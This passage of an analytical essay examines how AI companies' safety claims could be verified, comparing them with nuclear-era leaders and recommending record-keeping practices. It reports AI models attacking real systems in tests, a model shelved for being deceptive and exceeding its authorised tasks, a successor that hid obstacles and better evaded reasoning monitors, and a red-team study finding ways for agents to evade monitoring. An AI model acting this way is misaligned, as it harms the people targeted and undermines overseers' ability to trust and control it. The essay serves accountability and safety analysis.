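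The institute also tested a likely excuse, that the model attacked because it thought it was in a simulation. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes replaying the scenario and telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person. The model attacked just as often, although when asked separately it often said that attacking would be harmful. A mistaken belief that the target was simulated therefore can't explain the behaviour, at least in that scenario. The institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, so its results don't show how often an ordinary customer would see such an attack. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may disappear when they don't think they are being tested.

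Meta and Google later confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, according to reports by CNN in August and *The Indian Express* in September. An admission is easier to make once competitors have made the same one, but Anthropic's first disclosure came before those reports. To judge how voluntary that disclosure was, a historian would need to know when Anthropic learned of each break-in and whether the system's owner had noticed first.

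Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic cited the incidents when it raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". In the same August risk report, the company disclosed that it had run 133 million chats with contractors without its filters against biological weapons. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), it had failed to notice the gap for eleven months and had to revise an earlier risk rating for the worse. Like Hilliard Paige's letter to Shea, this admission contains details that someone could later check, which a statement such as "We should have been more careful" would not.

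### OpenAI's shelved model and its pause

Leaders who say they put safety first should sometimes lose money because of it. In late September 2026, OpenAI gave outsiders two chances to check for such losses.

On 28 September Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The *Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. The two accounts are compatible, but a reader who saw only Jain's would not know what had gone wrong.

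At the time, OpenAI had also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, from 20 September to 1 October, because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. In August, it had announced another pause, a two-week halt to only some of its training. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, the company said it now trains its frontier models without live internet access and can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

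According to company and press reports, the leaders in both cases raised a risk and acted on it. Shelving the model was probably the more expensive decision, since it delayed OpenAI's next flagship product, while the pause lasted eleven days. But business customers don't want software that deceives them or exceeds its instructions, so a company unconcerned about catastrophe might have shelved the same model. How OpenAI handled a model with a danger that customers would never notice would be a better test of its priorities.

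OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. OpenAI reported that it scored about the same as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. In two tests, it more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work. According to the accompanying technical document, quoted by Mowshowitz, the model also showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated, and in some tests was better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning. GPT-6.2 Astra may have met the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed, or OpenAI may have relaxed it. An outsider could tell only by comparing the scores of both models with a pass mark written down before the tests.

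*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (METR, 2026) describes an outside check on another part of OpenAI's conduct. Two researchers spent three weeks testing the system that OpenAI used in July to monitor its own AI agents, and found several ways for an agent to evade it. OpenAI had been warning about powerful AI since 2015, but the researchers found that when they began, it was not monitoring its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward. The company says it now monitors every such run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

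These cases are also a selected sample. The public hears about a pause when a company announces it or someone tells a reporter, but rarely hears about one that executives considered and rejected.

### Dangers that leaders seldom mention

Asilomar's organisers wrote down which subjects they were leaving out. AI leaders have no common agenda to inspect, but a reader can compare what they talk about with lists drawn up by others, such as the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The frequencies below are rough judgements based on the leaders' best-known statements, and a proper count of their speeches might change them.

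| Danger | How often leaders name it | Where else it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction or loss of control | Often, since 2014 | Bengio's review |
| Biological weapons | Often, especially Amodei | Bengio's review and Anthropic's risk report |
| Lost jobs | Often, with changing forecasts | Bengio's review |
| AI speeding up AI research | Often in 2026 | METR's assessments |
| Too much power for AI companies | Seldom, and usually about a rival | OpenAI's emails of 2017 |
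| Many services failing together because they rely on a few AI systems | Seldom | Bengio's review |
| Loss of privacy | Seldom | Bengio's review |

A danger near the bottom of the table may still be getting attention. Leaders answer the questions interviewers ask, and they may leave routine problems to specialists who don't give speeches. Cerf barely discussed security in his 1990 interview, but he had been advising on it since his time at Stanford.

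Cyberattacks show how misleading an omission can be. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz found it odd that Anthropic left them out of the core threats in its August report. The company was testing its models' hacking abilities and had just disclosed what went wrong in those tests, but someone who saw only the contents page might conclude that it had neglected the subject. Mowshowitz understood the argument that a cyberattack may not be catastrophic enough on its own to be included, but thought the company needed to deal with cyberattacks in practice. People can argue with a deliberate omission, as they did with Berg and Singer.

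The power of AI companies is a harder case. In 2017 OpenAI's founders worried in private that Musk or Hassabis might become a dictator. Leaders have seldom said in public that their own companies could be dangerous in this way. Amodei did in *The Adolescence of Technology*, and conceded that it was awkward for the head of an AI company to say so. Nine months later Anthropic filed a prospectus. Mowshowitz reads it as letting the founders largely run the company indefinitely through a special share. The founders may believe that this protects the company from investors who care less about safety. Whatever their reasons, Amodei has warned of the risk, and the filing shows what he and his co-founders chose to do about it at their own company.

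The audience also affects which topics leaders raise. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has discussed catastrophe at length in essays and interviews. In the company's prospectus, Mowshowitz found only brief mentions of existential risk, all in the passive voice, and thought Anthropic was trying to sound as much like a normal company as possible. Someone who read only the prospectus would badly underestimate how much Amodei talks about disaster.

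### Where the comparison with earlier leaders fails

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. These works usually justify the comparison on the grounds that both technologies came from scientific breakthroughs, have peaceful and military uses, and could do harm on a global scale. They also list large differences. AI is software with uses throughout the economy, which makes it hard to monitor. It is developing much faster, private companies lead the work, and there is no agreement about its dangers like the one that followed Hiroshima.

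Hatz argues that the analogy can be useful despite these differences, and sometimes because of them. In 1946, for example, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union rejected it, on one reading because it would have locked in America's lead. Someone designing an AI treaty can learn from that failure without believing that chips are like uranium. Hatz's argument is a good reason to use history when thinking about policy, but a weaker reason to expect Altman to behave as Groves did.

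The checks on testimony depend less on the technology because they concern how people remember and present their own decisions. But AI leaders differ from the leaders of earlier projects in important ways.

AI lab leaders are speaking before the outcome is known, so hindsight can't have distorted their views of it, but nobody can check their predictions yet either. Their statements may also change what happens. If governments heed Amodei's call for a slowdown and nothing terrible follows, his warnings will look exaggerated, as precautions often do when nothing goes wrong.

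Most of what AI lab leaders say is public, and much of it is for investors or regulators. Groves claimed that he never told anyone what he felt about the bomb's prospects. The emails from Musk's lawsuit are a better match for the Farm Hall recordings than a chief executive's speech is. It would be unfair to conclude from such a speech that AI leaders are less candid than the German physicists.

Many AI lab leaders talk openly about the risk of extinction, whereas the physicists at Los Alamos kept their fear of igniting the atmosphere secret. This openness makes it easier to show that AI leaders have raised the danger, but readers can give them too much credit for it, because signing a sentence about extinction doesn't show that they weighed the risk.

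Finally, governments ran most of the earlier programmes. Historians could read Groves's letters and the minutes of Truman's meetings because officials eventually had to file, declassify and release them. No such process applies to a private company's internal messages, which may never become public unless somebody sues.

### The Compton constant

People arguing about AI also borrow from nuclear history, including parts that are probably untrue. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), by Engels, Baek and colleagues including the physicist Max Tegmark, proposed the term "Compton constant" for the probability that people lose control of a very powerful AI. The name refers to the limit of three in a million that Arthur Compton supposedly set before the first atomic test.

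The group studied whether a weaker AI can supervise a stronger one, using four games that included debating and looking for hidden flaws in code. They rated the players with Elo scores, the chess system in which a player with a 400-point advantage should win about ten games out of eleven. They estimated that with a 400-point gap, supervision would succeed about 52 per cent of the time in the debating game and less than 14 per cent of the time in the other three. *The Guardian*, in *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence or risk it escaping human control* (2025), reported that Tegmark put the danger from highly advanced AI at 90 per cent. He urged companies to calculate their own figures, and hoped that if several did, this would create the political will for global safety rules.

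The article repeated the doubtful story that Compton had calculated the odds at slightly less than one in three million. Tegmark's proposal doesn't depend on that story, because a company ought to be able to say how likely it thinks disaster is, whatever Compton did. But the story makes the task sound simpler than it is. Konopinski and his colleagues could compare two physical rates and choose assumptions that exaggerated the danger. A company's estimate of its Compton constant would depend mostly on its judgements about how a debating game relates to control of the world and how far ahead of its supervisors the AI would be.

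Tegmark used the atomic scientists as an example of care, but in 2026 Alex Zhao, a researcher at OpenAI, used them as an example of recklessness. Commenting on a petition called Pacing the Frontier, he wrote that the Manhattan Project "thought they might ignite all of the oxygen in the atmosphere" and went ahead with the test anyway. He feared that competition with China would push AI developers into similar risks. The physicists had worried about nitrogen, not oxygen, and those who had done the calculation were confident by the time of the test that the air would not burn.

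His fear about competition is reasonable. A better example of what he fears from the Manhattan Project is Compton's decision to build a reactor in the middle of Chicago, partly to save a few weeks.

### Records worth keeping

Companies could make all these checks easier by deciding now what to preserve. Dated numerical forecasts would be the most useful, including the ones Anthropic removed from METR's study. Nobody can grade a single forecast of extinction, but a company makes many smaller predictions, such as whether a model will pass a dangerous test by a certain date. If its leaders give 100 unrelated events a 10 per cent chance each, about ten should happen. If the forecasts were right, 20 or more would happen in only about one in 500 such sets. That result would give historians good reason to distrust the same leaders' estimates of larger risks. Dated figures would also keep leaders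 from later misremembering how worried or confident they had been.

Dissents should be in the dissenter's own words, together with the reply. Shea's handwritten postscript to Paige reveals more about his thinking than either interview he gave decades later. Anthropic has already tried something like this. It published its pilot report on misalignment, by Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), with a review by two of their coworkers and another by METR.

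Minutes of major decisions would need to record the alternatives, who heard about the danger, and what would have changed the leaders' minds. Someone other than the chief executive should write them, to avoid repeating the arrangement in which Groves kept the minutes of the committee that was supposed to supervise him. They should cover decisions to go ahead as well as decisions to stop, so that the record of OpenAI's pause in September 2026 is not all that future readers have, with nothing on the months when no one paused.

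Companies will still want to keep some of this secret. They could give an unredacted copy to an outside archive with a fixed date for opening it, as people do with oral histories. They could also keep a list of what they cut from the public version and why. Anthropic (2025) let METR and an internal team see everything it had removed from the pilot report, and asked both to say whether the cuts were appropriate. The terms of such reviews have varied since then. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed their review altogether, though it cut nothing.

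The main obstacle is probably legal. Brockman's private notes were shown to a jury, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full evidence behind METR's study. Executives who expect their records to be exposed this way may write less down, and an archive with a fixed opening date would not necessarily protect those records from a court order. However, Anthropic's safety policy includes a plan to record all critical AI development activity to detect security threats and misconduct by its staff or its models. The company could extend that plan to the meetings where its leaders decide what to build and release.
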